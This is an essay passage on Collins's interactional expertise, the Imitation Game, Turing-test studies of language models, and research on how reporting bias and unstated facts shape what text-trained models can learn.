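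He has since become less confident about the lions, and now sees barriers to understanding between species that he does not see between human groups. His everyday example, which doesn't depend on the lions, is that people who have used a wheelchair since birth talk about walking and climbing stairs as fluently as anyone else. If fluency required doing these things, their speech would be noticeably limited.

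### Hammers and anvils

Collins also imagines a community whose members hammer on anvils and speak a Hammer-and-Anvil Language. On Dreyfus's view, people have to hammer to speak it fluently, whereas Collins thinks they have to spend time with people who hammer. On his view, years of talking with the hammerers will make someone fluent even if they have never lifted a hammer, but hammering every day in a remote valley, out of reach of the others, will not.

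Contributory expertise is the ability to carry out a practice and add to it. The hammerers in the community have it, and so, in his way, does the one in the valley. Interactional expertise is the fluency of people who talk with practitioners but do not practise. Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, placed it between knowledge that people can state as propositions and skills held in the body. Interactional experts know much more than the vocabulary, and can judge whether a plan is sensible or a result is suspicious. They still could not do the work themselves, just as they could not learn to ride a bicycle by talking to cyclists.

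His best argument that such expertise exists is that labour is divided even within a single field. Detecting gravitational waves, the ripples in space from colliding black holes, takes many kinds of specialist. Each practises one speciality, or perhaps two, and has to understand the other specialists well enough to work with them. A physicist who builds lasers therefore knows most of the field in the same way as a sociologist who has spent years in the physicists' company. By this argument, the sociologist lacks only one practical skill that the laser builder has.

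The comparison overstates how much the sociologist has in common with the physicists. Physicists have all studied physics, and most did laboratory work as students, so a laser builder already has a good deal of related practice when discussing mirrors. The argument does show that people constantly make sound judgements about work they cannot do, but not how much related practice they need first.

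Another puzzle is how words could hold something that nobody can put into words. Collins answers that speaking is a practice, which people learn among other speakers. Fluent speakers produce and accept sentences that break the rules of grammar, and they know which breaches are acceptable without having a rule for it. He thinks that learning to talk about a trade similarly includes learning to make judgements that nobody could have listed in advance. He suggests that this knowledge may lie in nuance, rhythm or the pattern of emphasis, but writes "I do not know". Since he has no account of how people acquire understanding from talk, his case for the second premise relies on evidence that they do.

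### The Imitation Game

The evidence comes from a version of a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is the person. In Collins's Imitation Game, both hidden participants are people. One has contributory expertise in some practice, and the other pretends to have it. The judge, who also has this expertise, asks any questions that might expose the pretender. If judges do no better than chance, the pretender passes.

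In *Experiments with interactional expertise*, Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006) ran such games on colour-blindness and other subjects. Judges could not distinguish people who were well socialised in a group's language from its full members, but could pick out people who were poorly socialised in it.

In another set of games, blind people posed as sighted. Blind people have listened to sighted people talk about the visible world all their lives, so Collins expected them to have interactional expertise in it. Few sighted people have spent long listening to the blind, so for comparison he had sighted people pose as blind, with blind judges. The judges were right about 57 times in 100 when blind people were pretending and 93 times in 100 when sighted people were (correct identifications exceeded failures by 13% and 86% of the total). Guessing would give 50, but Collins did not expect exactly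 that, because a pretender also needs the separate skill of lying convincingly.

The two sets of games differed in their judges as well as their pretenders, so Collins calls the comparison only a "quasi-control". Blind judges may have known better questions to ask because they have had more reason to think about how blind and sighted lives differ. That could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. The pattern also fits other games in which the pretenders had grown up surrounded by the talk they were imitating, such as those where gay people posed as straight.

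The argument about language models faces a harder problem, because the blind participants lacked only one sense and a text-only model lacks them all. The participants had lived among the same tables, staircases and weather as everyone else, and had learned about them by touch and sound as well as from words.

### Seven questions about gravitational waves

Collins also took the test himself. He had been studying gravitational-wave physicists for more than thirty years, and thought it had taken him about ten to learn to talk like them. The news report *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes how an expert in the field set seven questions, which Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered. Nine other researchers then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. Seven could not decide, and the other two chose Collins.

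The judges knew that Collins was one of the two, which makes the result more impressive. But all nine read the same pair of transcripts, so dull or careless answers from the physicist could have affected every judgment, and none of the judges could ask a follow-up question. Only two committed to an answer, and two people guessing at random would both be wrong a quarter of the time. The test shows that this sociologist could answer these seven questions in a way that physicists found credible.

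Collins did not learn only by talking, either. He says he spent as much time as he could around the apparatus, looking at it and getting the feel of it, and suspects he would have learned much more slowly otherwise. The TEA laser case poses the same difficulty, because the builders both talked to successful groups and saw their equipment.

### What a surgeon sees

Dreyfus never accepted that fluent talk amounted to understanding. In a 2007 exchange that he and the philosopher Evan Selinger had with Collins, he argued that someone who has mastered the way surgeons talk does not understand surgery unless they can tell thousands of different cuts apart and judge which is appropriate. He called a person without that ability "just dumb", like a baseball commentator who cannot tell a strike from a ball until the umpire calls it.

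Collins pointed to coaches and commentators who have never played their sport at a high level, and to committees whose members judge projects that no single member could carry out. He also proposed the Strong Interactional Hypothesis, that a person with the fullest possible interactional expertise is indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language, and that the two would therefore make the same judgements. For example, the poet Robert Graves served in the trenches of the First World War, and the novelist Sebastian Faulks wrote about them without having served there. According to the hypothesis, if Faulks had immersed himself completely in the soldiers' talk, even Graves could not have told from the writing that Faulks had never been there.

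Dreyfus and Collins are partly discussing different kinds of understanding. Suppose a surgeon telephones an interactional expert during an operation and describes a cut that is bleeding too much. The expert might give excellent advice, but the surgeon has already noticed the bleeding, recognised it as abnormal and put it into words. If the surgeon hands over the operation and leaves, the expert has to notice and recognise such problems by looking, and years of conversation may be no help. The Imitation Game cannot reveal this weakness because it is conducted entirely in words. Collins's version of understanding is the relevant one for a system that people use through language, but such a system depends on users who can see what matters and describe it.

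Preliminary games run by the researcher Theresa Schilhab also count against the hypothesis. Midwives who had no children could not pass as mothers, although they had attended many births. Collins suggests that the experience of giving birth might be absent from the midwives' language only because mothers seldom discuss it moment by moment. He may be right, since people rarely describe their pain at length to a midwife during a delivery. But if defenders explain every failure by saying that there was not enough talk, the hypothesis cannot be tested. A test requires a measure of immersion that does not depend on the result, such as hours of conversation on the subject, so that researchers can check whether more immersion leads to better imitation.

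### Cut off on an island

Although Collins emphasizes language, he doesn't think it can survive apart from practice. He imagines a large group of people who are fluent in the language of gravitational-wave physics and move to a distant island, where they lose touch with the physicists. At first they talk just as the physicists do, but then the two languages diverge. The physicists' language keeps changing as they build new equipment, and the islanders hear none of it. The islanders also adapt their language to life on the island. After some generations they have a perfectly good language, but it is no longer about gravitational waves.

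Collins has experienced a mild version of this. He has spent less time with the physicists since the mid-2000s, and he says his expertise has begun to fade, apart from a couple of boosts while he was writing books.

Like an islander, a language model goes out of date after its training ends, as practitioners change what they do and how they talk. Its developers can train a new version on newer text or let it search the web, which is like sending the island a supply ship with the latest journals but none of the physicists. The second cause of drift, the islanders' learning from one another, doesn't apply to a model that stays as it was when training ended. It could become important if developers trained later models largely on text that earlier models had written.

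### Computers without company

If a person can learn the language of a practice without a body suited to it, the same might be true of a computer. Lenat, who founded Cyc, argued that a computer could do without a human body, citing Madeleine, a severely disabled woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described in 1985. She had become fully fluent through long conversations with her carers. Collins sided with Lenat against Dreyfus and extended the argument to a living brain in a vat, provided that it had equipment for joining in conversation. He wrote that once we accept that people can do without one part of the body after another, there is no obvious point at which to stop.

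That argument is weak in the extreme case, where no body is left. The lack of an obvious stopping point doesn't prove there isn't one, and every real person in these examples, including Madeleine, had a body that could be hungry, tired or in pain. In the 2007 exchange, critics suggested that nobody could learn a human language without some sense of front and back, of moving forwards, and of having and losing things. Collins replied that they would have to show where the stripping away of the body must stop.

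Collins argued that a computer might not need a body, but he still denied that computers could learn a language. He thought that they only manipulate digital symbols and remain isolated from society even when surrounded by it. In a footnote, he defined a computer as something immersed only in symbols, and credited the brain in the vat with "mysterious properties" that let it be immersed in language. These definitions settle the question without any evidence about computers. His evidence was that computers of the time rejected an instruction with one misspelt word, while people read past such mistakes without noticing. Language models also read past them. Collins partly anticipated this, and said that better spelling correction would be a matter of statistics rather than understanding. But anyone who says that about every success is no longer relying on evidence about what computers can do.

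His recent version of the objection is better because it concerns where models get their words. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, argue that scientists learn whom to trust and what not to read through long face-to-face contact in expert groups. Models have had no such contact and have only the statistics of what they find on the internet. On this view, learning from the internet is not socialisation, however much of it a model takes in. Collins and Thorne write that models "cannot or do not currently access" the spoken discourse of closed groups. These are different claims, because if models merely do not have access, recordings and transcripts could supply what is missing. *More problems of large language models* (2026) classifies thirteen kinds of failure and likewise traces them mainly to sources of information, which can change.

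If models cannot be socialised at all, the reason must lie in how they learn. A newcomer who greets a colleague in the wrong way sees the colleague's reaction and does it differently next time. During its first stage of training, a model is corrected word by word, far more often than any apprentice. But each correction is based only on the word some writer used next, and nobody has reacted to anything the model produced. The second stage, in which people compare a model's answers, comes closer to socialisation, although most of these people are outsiders to the groups whose language the model is learning.

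A historian who has read thousands of letters by eighteenth-century sailors can tell an odd order from a normal one and might spot a forged letter by its tone, though no sailor has ever corrected her. This suggests that reading can teach a good deal about a group that no longer exists. Collins could fairly reply that the historian first learned ordinary language by living in a human society, then added a specialist language to it. A model has to get both from its corpus. Ordinary language is therefore the first place to look for tacit knowledge in a model, and it is also easier to test because any speaker can judge the results.

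### Five minutes of small talk

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, gave models the standard version of Turing's test. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and, in a second study, 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. They analyzed 1,023 games. The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the AI system for the human.

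| System | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B, without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5, without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules, to check that interrogators were paying attention. The persona was a set of written instructions to behave like a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who uses some slang, leaves out full stops, usually answers in fewer than five words and doesn't pretend to know much about the world. Neither successful model was an untuned text-only model. LLaMA-3.1-405B works only with text, but human feedback had shaped its answers, and GPT-4.5 also accepts images.

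This test resembles Collins's Imitation Game in one respect. Collins requires judges who practise the skill being tested, and everyone practises ordinary conversation. The undergraduates were also experts on student life in San Diego, and could have asked about slang or where to have lunch on campus. They still chose GPT-4.5 as the human over a fellow student in more than two thirds of games.

But the researchers helped the models by giving them the psychology department's current courses and a summary of the news since their training had ended. The persona also gave interrogators little to examine. The median game had eight messages, and a witness who answers in four words rarely has to reveal what he knows. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Few tried saying something strange to see how the witness would react, though this was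 one of the most effective approaches.

If interrogators had been unable to tell GPT-4.5 from a person, they would have judged it to be the human about half the time. They did so 73% of the time, so they noticed some difference and took it as a sign of humanity. Some chose ELIZA for a similar reason, because they thought no AI would be so rude. Jones and Bergen accept that the test measures how humanlike a system seems rather than its intelligence, but argue that superficial tricks alone could not beat a real person in a direct comparison. Such tricks might be enough in a five-minute chat with a stranger who judges mainly by style, and linguistic style was the most common kind of reason interrogators gave.

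Even with these reservations, the result counts against Collins's 2012 claim that computers could not speak any language fluently. He no longer defends that claim. Collins and colleagues write of the "remarkable linguistic fluency" of language models, and warn that the public will mistake it for expertise. This creates a problem for his argument for the second premise, which was that anyone who becomes fluent in a group's language acquires at least some of the group's practical understanding. If models are fluent and understand nothing, then fluency is not enough, and he needs another reason for believing that blind people and sociologists have acquired understanding. He could instead say that models are fluent only in ordinary language and that their fluency in specialist languages is superficial, but then practitioners ought to be able to show this by asking the right questions.

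### Physicists as judges

The obvious test would be an Imitation Game in which a model poses as a practitioner and practitioners judge it. Nobody appears to have published one. The closest work is by Collins and colleagues, two of whom are physicists at Cardiff University.

Collins, who by then had passed two Imitation Games as a physicist, wrote the questions for some informal trials. One was about whether detectors could pick up a "breathing" gravitational wave, which expands and contracts space symmetrically. A panel of models mostly described how detectors work. Some made bizarre suggestions that overlooked what everyone in the field takes for granted, such as that a detector with arms several kilometres long can't be turned, and that nobody knows beforehand when a wave will come or from which direction. This looks like just the kind of gap in practical understanding that Collins would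 expect.

Another prompt was a request for a physics journal article announcing that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses and a neutron star of 10. Such a detection is impossible because neutron stars cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, and a pair that included such a heavy black hole would give off waves at too low a frequency for LIGO to identify. Only one or two of the models noticed that the neutron star was too heavy, and none noticed the frequency problem.

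These failures are poor evidence about socialisation. The limit on the mass of a neutron star is in the published literature, so a model could learn it without overhearing physicists talk. The researchers also presented the detection as a fact and asked for an article, which encouraged the models to accept it, much as the goat puzzle encouraged the usual answer to the Monty Hall problem. A model may have known the limit and failed to apply it. To find out, the researchers could have asked the same models how heavy a neutron star can be. They could also have given the prompt to people who had read widely about gravitational waves but never met anyone who studies them.

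The two physicists also set eleven questions on established physics, such as whether gravitational waves exist and whether a deeper law explains the fine-structure constant, a number that measures the strength of electromagnetism. Each physicist marked the answers out of ten. ChatGPT 5.1, which is a tuned commercial system and not a text-only model, received marks between 6 and 10, with an average just under 8. The marks show that it gives a mostly accurate account of settled science. But the physicists did not mark any physicist's answers alongside ChatGPT's, so we cannot tell whether they would have taken it for a colleague.

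Repeating the 2006 test with new questions would come closer. Physicists would compare answers from a practising colleague, a model, a sociologist with years of immersion and an outsider who had only read the literature. The answers would be of similar length and in the same plain style, and the physicists would need to be able to ask follow-up questions. If Collins is right about socialisation, they should identify the model about as often as the outsider and much more often than the sociologist. If they mistake the model for their colleague as often as they mistake the sociologist for him or her, Collins will have to accept that a system can acquire interactional expertise without socialisation, or give up the Imitation Game as a test of it.

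## How unstated facts leave traces in text

Collins could not explain how a group's talk holds its practical understanding. Linguists and computer scientists can partly explain this for written language. What writers know affects which words they use together, so it can leave a pattern across thousands of sentences even if no single sentence states it. A program that learns to predict text can pick up such patterns. But writers also skip what they expect readers to know, which distorts the patterns.

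### Words and their neighbours

In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris argued that words with different meanings also differ in the contexts where they occur. Three years later the English linguist J. R. Firth wrote, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Researchers call this idea the distributional hypothesis. One way to make it precise is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a sentence with how often they would do so by chance:

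PMI(x, y) = log₂ [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) p(y) ) ]

Here p(x) is the share of sentences that contain x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the words appear together as often as expected by chance, and each additional point doubles that rate.

In an imaginary corpus of a million sentences, "fridge" appears in 1,000, "sniffed" in 500, and each of the four words below in 2,000. If the words were distributed at random, each of the four would share, on average, two sentences with "fridge" and one with "sniffed". The counts invented for this example differ from these averages.

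| Word | Sentences with "fridge" | PMI | Sentences with "sniffed" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| milk | 64 | 5 | 16 | 4 |
| yoghurt | 32 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| flour | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| magnet | 128 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the corpus contains a few sentences about yoghurt going off in warm weather but none about milk doing so. The scores for milk resemble those for yoghurt much more than those for flour or magnets. A program that treats words with similar scores alike will therefore correctly predict that milk goes off in warm weather too.

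The magnet has the highest score with "fridge", even though people don't keep magnets cold, because PMI measures how strongly two words go together but not why. In this example, "sniffed" separates the magnet from the food. Real systems use many thousands of neighbouring words and usually compress each word's scores into a few hundred numbers, called a word vector. This is still guessing by resemblance, and it would give the wrong answer for a food that people keep in the fridge and sniff but that hardly ever spoils.

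### Why prediction rewards inference

A language model learns from the penalty described earlier, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, describe what such a model has to match. Every text comes from someone with a particular state of the world in mind, which they call w. The model never observes w. It only gets the text z, whose overall probability is an average over all the states that a writer might have had in mind:

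p(z) = Σ p(w) p(z | w)

A text is much more likely to open with "We swung our swords" if the speaker is a Viking hero than if he is reviewing a coffee maker. Those words are therefore evidence about the speaker's situation, and so about what will come next.

Suppose a story reads, "The power had been off for two days. Ana took a mouthful of milk and", and the next word is "gagged". Suppose also that writers continue this way 30% of the time if the milk has gone off and 0.1% of the time if it is fresh. A model that puts the chance of bad milk at 90% gives "gagged" a probability of about 0.27 and gets a penalty of 1.3. A model that doesn't account for the power cut, and puts the chance of bad milk at its everyday level of 2%, gives the word a probability of about 0.007 and gets a penalty of 5.0.

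In some stories the milk turns out to be fine, and then the first model may do slightly worse. Over many stories, the average penalty is

H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

where p stands for how often each word really follows and q for the model's probabilities. H(p) is the unpredictability of the writing itself, which no model can reduce. D(p ‖ q) is the cost of the model's errors, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. Since the true frequencies depend on whether the milk is off, a model that works this out can get closer to them.

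But a model could also lower its penalty without tracking the state of the milk, by learning that "power", "off", "milk" and "gagged" tend to occur together. The two methods would make different predictions about a carton left for two days in a parked removal van, if few writers had ever described one. Tracking the milk also lowers the penalty only slightly, because most words in a story depend much more on grammar and topic than on the milk's condition. This may be why the smallest model that Hoffmann and colleagues tested did little better than guessing on WinoGrande, while larger models trained on the same text did better.

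Porada, Sordoni and Cheung (2021), in *Does Pre-training Induce Systematic Inference?*, tested whether a text-only model infers specific facts from general ones. They trained BERT, a small model that predicts words hidden anywhere in a sentence, on Wikipedia and a collection of books. At twenty points during training, they inserted general statements, such as "A bird can fly", into a batch of text. If BERT knew about robins by reasoning from what it knew about birds, each insertion should have made it more likely to complete "A robin can" with "fly". By the end of training, the insertions raised the probability of the right word no more than that of a deliberately mismatched one. Throughout the second half of training, the insertions also did more to make BERT call a robin a fish than a bird.

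BERT nevertheless got better at such facts during training, so Porada and colleagues concluded that it learned them from words that occur together. Their result covers one small model, one type of inference and one adjustment at a time. After extra training on labelled examples, the same model judged such statements correctly 89% of the time, even when it had to supply the fact that a robin is a bird. So it could learn to combine facts, although predicting text had not been enough to teach it to. Knowledge that comes from co-occurrence still supports the third premise of the argument, but the finding is more worrying for facts whose words rarely appear near each other.

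### What writers reveal without reporting it

Psychologists measure implicit associations by timing people as they sort words. Most people are quicker when flowers share a key with pleasant words and insects share one with unpleasant words than when the pairings are swapped. Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, looked for the same associations in word vectors computed from 840 billion words of web text. They measured how close the vectors were to one another instead of reaction times. Flower names were closer than insect names to the pleasant words, and the vectors also reproduced prejudices about race and gender that people show in the timed test.

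They then measured how much closer the name of each of fifty occupations was to words for women than to words for men. This difference had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in the United States. Enough sentences like "the nurse took off her coat" together give a fairly accurate record of which jobs women hold, even though their writers weren't trying to report on the labour market. Gender is an unusually easy case because writers in English constantly have to mention it when they use pronouns, whereas no pronoun indicates whether something spoils in the heat.

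In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings* (2022), Gabriel Grand and colleagues recovered knowledge that grammar does not force anyone to express. They drew a line through the space of word vectors from words like "small" to words like "large", and noted where each animal's name fell along it. A line from "safe" to "dangerous" puts the same animals in a different order, since dolphins and alligators, for example, are similar in size but not in danger. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, the positions often agreed with people's ratings. The vectors come from text alone, so the way people write about animals carries information about their relative sizes.

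In *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020) drew on earlier studies in which psychologists had asked people to list the properties of everyday things. They turned the most common answers for 266 things into sentences with a missing word. Each thing had ten prompts, each adding one property to the last, for a total of 2,660. They tested BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, both trained only on text and given no extra training for the task. Given only that something has fur, the larger version of RoBERTa ranked "dog", "cat" and "fox" highest. "Bear" ranked first once the prompt added that the thing is big and brown, has claws and teeth, eats, and lives in woods.

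The researchers scored each answer by the reciprocal of the right word's rank among about 21,000 words, so first place scored 1, second place a half, and so on. The larger RoBERTa averaged 0.23 when given one property. When given ten, the four models averaged between about 0.5 and 0.85. A perfect score was impossible because the listed properties of a buffalo, for instance, also fit a cow.

This is good evidence that the models had connected the properties with the right things, but weaker evidence that they had recovered anything unstated. Both had trained on Wikipedia, where somebody has certainly written that bears have fur. A second test is more revealing. People who had to say what a bear has most often answered fur, claws and teeth. The larger RoBERTa, completing "Everyone knows that a bear has", favoured teeth and claws, followed by eyes and ears. The eyes and ears are correct, and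 people probably left them out because they apply to nearly every animal. (Its fifth choice was horns.)

### More murders than breaths

Why people leave such things out is a question that the philosopher Paul Grice tried to answer in 1975. He argued that conversation is cooperative, and that people expect one another to follow four maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
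- Quality: say only what you believe and have evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Someone who hears "Sam's just had cereal" looks for a connection with the milk because they expect the remark to be relevant (the maxim of relation). The speaker doesn't add that people pour milk on cereal because the listener doesn't need to be told (the maxim of quantity). Cooperative speakers therefore produce a very uneven record of the world.

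Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, examined reporting bias in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Reporting bias is the mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. "Murdered" appears 2,843,529 times in the text and "breathed" 725,034 times. The text describes people as late about fifteen times as often as on time. The same bias affects how often it mentions different kinds of accident.

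| Vehicle | Crashes in the United States, 2006 | Mentions of a crash or accident |
|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 |

The columns don't cover the same events, since the mentions can include crashes from any country and any year, as well as fictional ones. Even so, a program that used mentions to measure how often crashes happen would estimate that planes crash more than twice as often as motorcycles. Hand-built systems can make the same mistake. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Lenat's story that Cyc once inferred that everybody born before 1900 was famous, because its knowledge base included only famous people from that time.

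Obviousness is probably only one reason facts go unstated. People also write about what they care about, so reporters covering a forest fire count the houses lost and leave out the chipmunks. Some facts are unusual but too trivial to mention, such as a scratch on somebody's left arm. And people rarely have a reason to write down knowledge so basic that children acquire it before they can talk, such as the fact that an object can't be in two places at once.

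The maxims that cause these omissions also help a reader to reverse them. If writers mention only what is worth mentioning, then a reference to a blue pencil suggests that pencils are usually some other colour. Gordon and Van Durme list several constructions that reveal what the writer takes for granted. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that a person has two legs. In "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break", the word "but" signals that dropped glasses usually break. Someone who complains of not sleeping for days implies that people normally sleep every day. A reader can therefore learn much more about how often people sleep from one such complaint than from counting how often they write "slept". These traces are uneven too, and people still write more often about planes that crashed than about planes that landed.

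A language model could use such constructions because it predicts words in context. After "I dropped the glass, but it", training penalizes a model for giving "didn't" a low probability whenever that word comes next. Raw counts, like those for murder and breathing, therefore overstate the problem for language models.

### From what people do with things to what things are like

The bias should do the most damage to physical common sense, because much of it is too obvious to mention. In *Do Neural Language Representations Learn Physical Commonsense?*, Forbes, Holtzman and Choi (2019) divided this knowledge into three kinds of link. The first links an object to a property (a boat needs fuel), the second links an object to a use (people drive boats), and the third links a use to a property without naming any object (if people can plug something in, it probably runs on electricity). People write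 about the first two kinds all the time but don't need to write down the third.

The researchers collected more than 200,000 judgements from people, some about objects in photographs, and trained several text-based systems on part of this data. BERT, the best of these systems, had no access to the photographs. Scores are F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a system's positive answers that are right with the share of true links it finds. BERT's scores, averaged across objects, were 0.74 for linking objects to properties, compared with a person's 0.78, and 0.87 for linking objects to uses, compared with the person's 0.83. For linking uses to properties, its score averaged across uses was only 0.36, compared with the person's 0.65.

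Forbes and colleagues concluded that such models "still only learn associations that are explicitly written down", but the evidence is mixed. Their averaged scores give rare uses the same weight as common ones. If every answer counts equally instead, BERT scores 0.37 and the person 0.40. The human scores come from only fifty examples per task. The researchers also had to use the objects in photographs to infer which properties go with which uses, so an answer could be sensible in general but wrong for the object pictured. That would help explain why the person did so badly.

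They also found no sign that BERT did better with words that are common in text, and took this to mean that "only new designs—not more data" would help. Larger text-only models do better on WinoGrande, which makes that doubtful, although the test covers much more than physical knowledge.

### Does a bigger model escape the bias?

Vered Shwartz and Yejin Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, found that models gave more plausible estimates than raw text counts for common actions that people seldom mention. But the models also overestimated very rare events and properties, which text already overreports.

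Colour provides a simple test, since almost everyone knows that ripe bananas are yellow but "green banana" is the more common phrase. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues collected people's judgements of the colours of 521 common objects for *The World of an Octopus* (2021). Text-only models' answers matched the skewed proportions of colours in text more closely than they matched people's judgements. Models also trained on images did better. All of these models were small by later standards, so we can't tell from this result whether large models have the same bias.

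More text of the same kind may not help, because people keep leaving out the same things however much they write. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, tested this with models that learn from pictures and captions together. Grice's maxims explain why captions rarely give the position of one thing relative to another. Someone who posts a picture of a cat and a dog has no reason to write that the cat is on the left. The researchers estimated that only 0.1% of the captions in one collection of about two billion actually described a spatial relation. Negation was as rare, and about 0.2% of captions placed a scene before or after some event.

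They then tested 32 versions of a model called OpenCLIP that differed in size and amount of training. Scores on questions about position stayed close to the 25% that guessing would give, regardless of size or training. The models did worse than guessing on negation, at around 12%, because they tended to ignore the word "not" and pick the description that should have been excluded. Scores on counting, which captions mention more often, did improve with size, but much too slowly to reach human performance.

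The collection still held about two million captions with a spatial relation, far more than any child hears. So rarity alone does not explain the failure, and the method of learning probably mattered too. OpenCLIP learns to match whole captions with whole pictures, and it can usually do that without working out what is on the left. Models that generate text about pictures did much better. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on position and 64.7% on negation. But OpenAI has not published its training data, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from size.

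These findings apply only weakly to text-only models. A caption accompanies a picture that the reader can see, whereas a novelist has to tell readers where things are and what happened first. Books are full of "before", "after" and "not". The study's most useful result for the argument about language is that people rarely put such information in captions unless asked. Participants described 100 photographs. Under ordinary instructions, two of the captions contained a negation and two described what came before or after. When the instructions asked for these things, the numbers rose to 52 and 44. In Collins's terms, the ordinary captions left out relational tacit knowledge.

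### Proofs about ideal learners

Two groups led by the computer scientist William Merrill have used proofs to study what can be learned from text, a question that experiments on particular models can't settle. They were partly responding to Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's claim that a system trained only on the form of language cannot in principle learn meaning.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, started from computer code. Programmers often write tests asserting that two expressions have the same value, and they normally expect these tests to pass, so code contains indirect evidence of what its expressions mean. The researchers imagined a learner with perfect access to such evidence, able to find out whether any two expressions have the same value in any given context. By their definition, the learner understands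 the language if it can represent each expression in a way that always shows which expressions are equal.

If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one equal to the expression, then represents the expression by that string's position in the order. "2 + 6" and "4 + 4" both lead to the same string, so they get the same number.

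The method fails when values depend on context. Suppose a language contains a hidden number m, which may be infinite, and an expression that is true whenever n is less than m. The learner must determine whether this expression is always equal to "true". It tries n = 10, n = 1,000 and n = 1,000,000, and each time the answer is yes. But m might be infinite or it might be 1,000,001, and no finite number of questions can rule out every finite m. The learner will therefore be wrong about some n.

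English is more like the second language, because "it" and "here" change their reference all the time, so the positive result does not apply to English. But Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, and their negative result counts a single error as failure, even for a number larger than anyone will ever use. They note that if n has an upper limit, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about twenty questions for numbers up to a million. A person with only the same answers would do no better, so the proof identifies a limit on a type of evidence more than a defect peculiar to machines.

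The 2022 proof has a more favourable result, which depends on assumptions about writers. It concerns entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is, so "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". In the simplest version of the proof, a speaker who knows how many cats John has chooses at random between saying any of the true sentences and stopping.

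Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one, two or three cats, and a speaker can say that he has at least one, at least two or at least three. At each step, the speaker is equally likely to say any of the true sentences or to stop. Each option therefore has a probability of one third if John has two cats, and one quarter if he has three. The probability of hearing "at least two" twice in a row is ¼ × (1/9 + 1/16), or about 0.043. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least one" is the same, because "at least one" is true whenever "at least two" is. The probability of "at least two" followed by "at least three" is only about 0.016, because "at least three" is false if John has two cats. Somebody who knew the probabilities but no English could tell which sentence entails which.

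Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random, so Merrill and colleagues extended the proof to speakers who follow something like Grice's maxims. These prefer sentences that tell the listener more and cost less effort. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(x, y) / p(x, stop) = p(y, y) / p(y, stop)

Each side of the equation divides the chance that the speaker goes on to say y by the chance that the speaker stops. Repeating y takes effort and adds no information. If x entails y, saying y after x is just as pointless, so the two ratios are equal.

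Real text doesn't meet these assumptions. The proof requires exact probabilities, and a corpus provides only a sample. Merrill and colleagues estimated that counting sentences would work for four-word sentences in a corpus of about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly what GPT-3 trained on. Ten-word sentences would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million such corpora. A language model might avoid this problem because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never met. But the formula depends on how likely people are to say the same thing twice in a row, which happens so rarely that training penalises a model little for estimating that likelihood badly. In the researchers' experiment, which used an artificial language with seven expressions and three possible situations, a simple model did let them distinguish entailment from non-entailment more often than chance.

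The assumption about speakers is also false. It implies that repetition is always wasted effort because listeners absorb everything at once, but people repeat themselves in case a listener has missed the point. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) tried a similar test on ordinary sentences and real language models. The test detected entailment well above chance, though imperfectly, across many models and sets of sentences. But it worked in the opposite direction to the theory's prediction, and when they rechecked the derivation, they found it had not allowed for how redundant human writing is.

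This reversal is stronger evidence against the theory of speakers than against the second premise. Writers restate and summarize, so later sentences tend to repeat what earlier ones implied, and this repetition also leaves a pattern in the text. The 2022 paper includes a more general proof that covers such cases. As long as any difference in meaning changes the probability of some text, an ideal model of the text contains enough information to recover that difference. However, the proof doesn't include a method for recovering it or show that a practical one exists.

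## Colour, touch and taste learned from words

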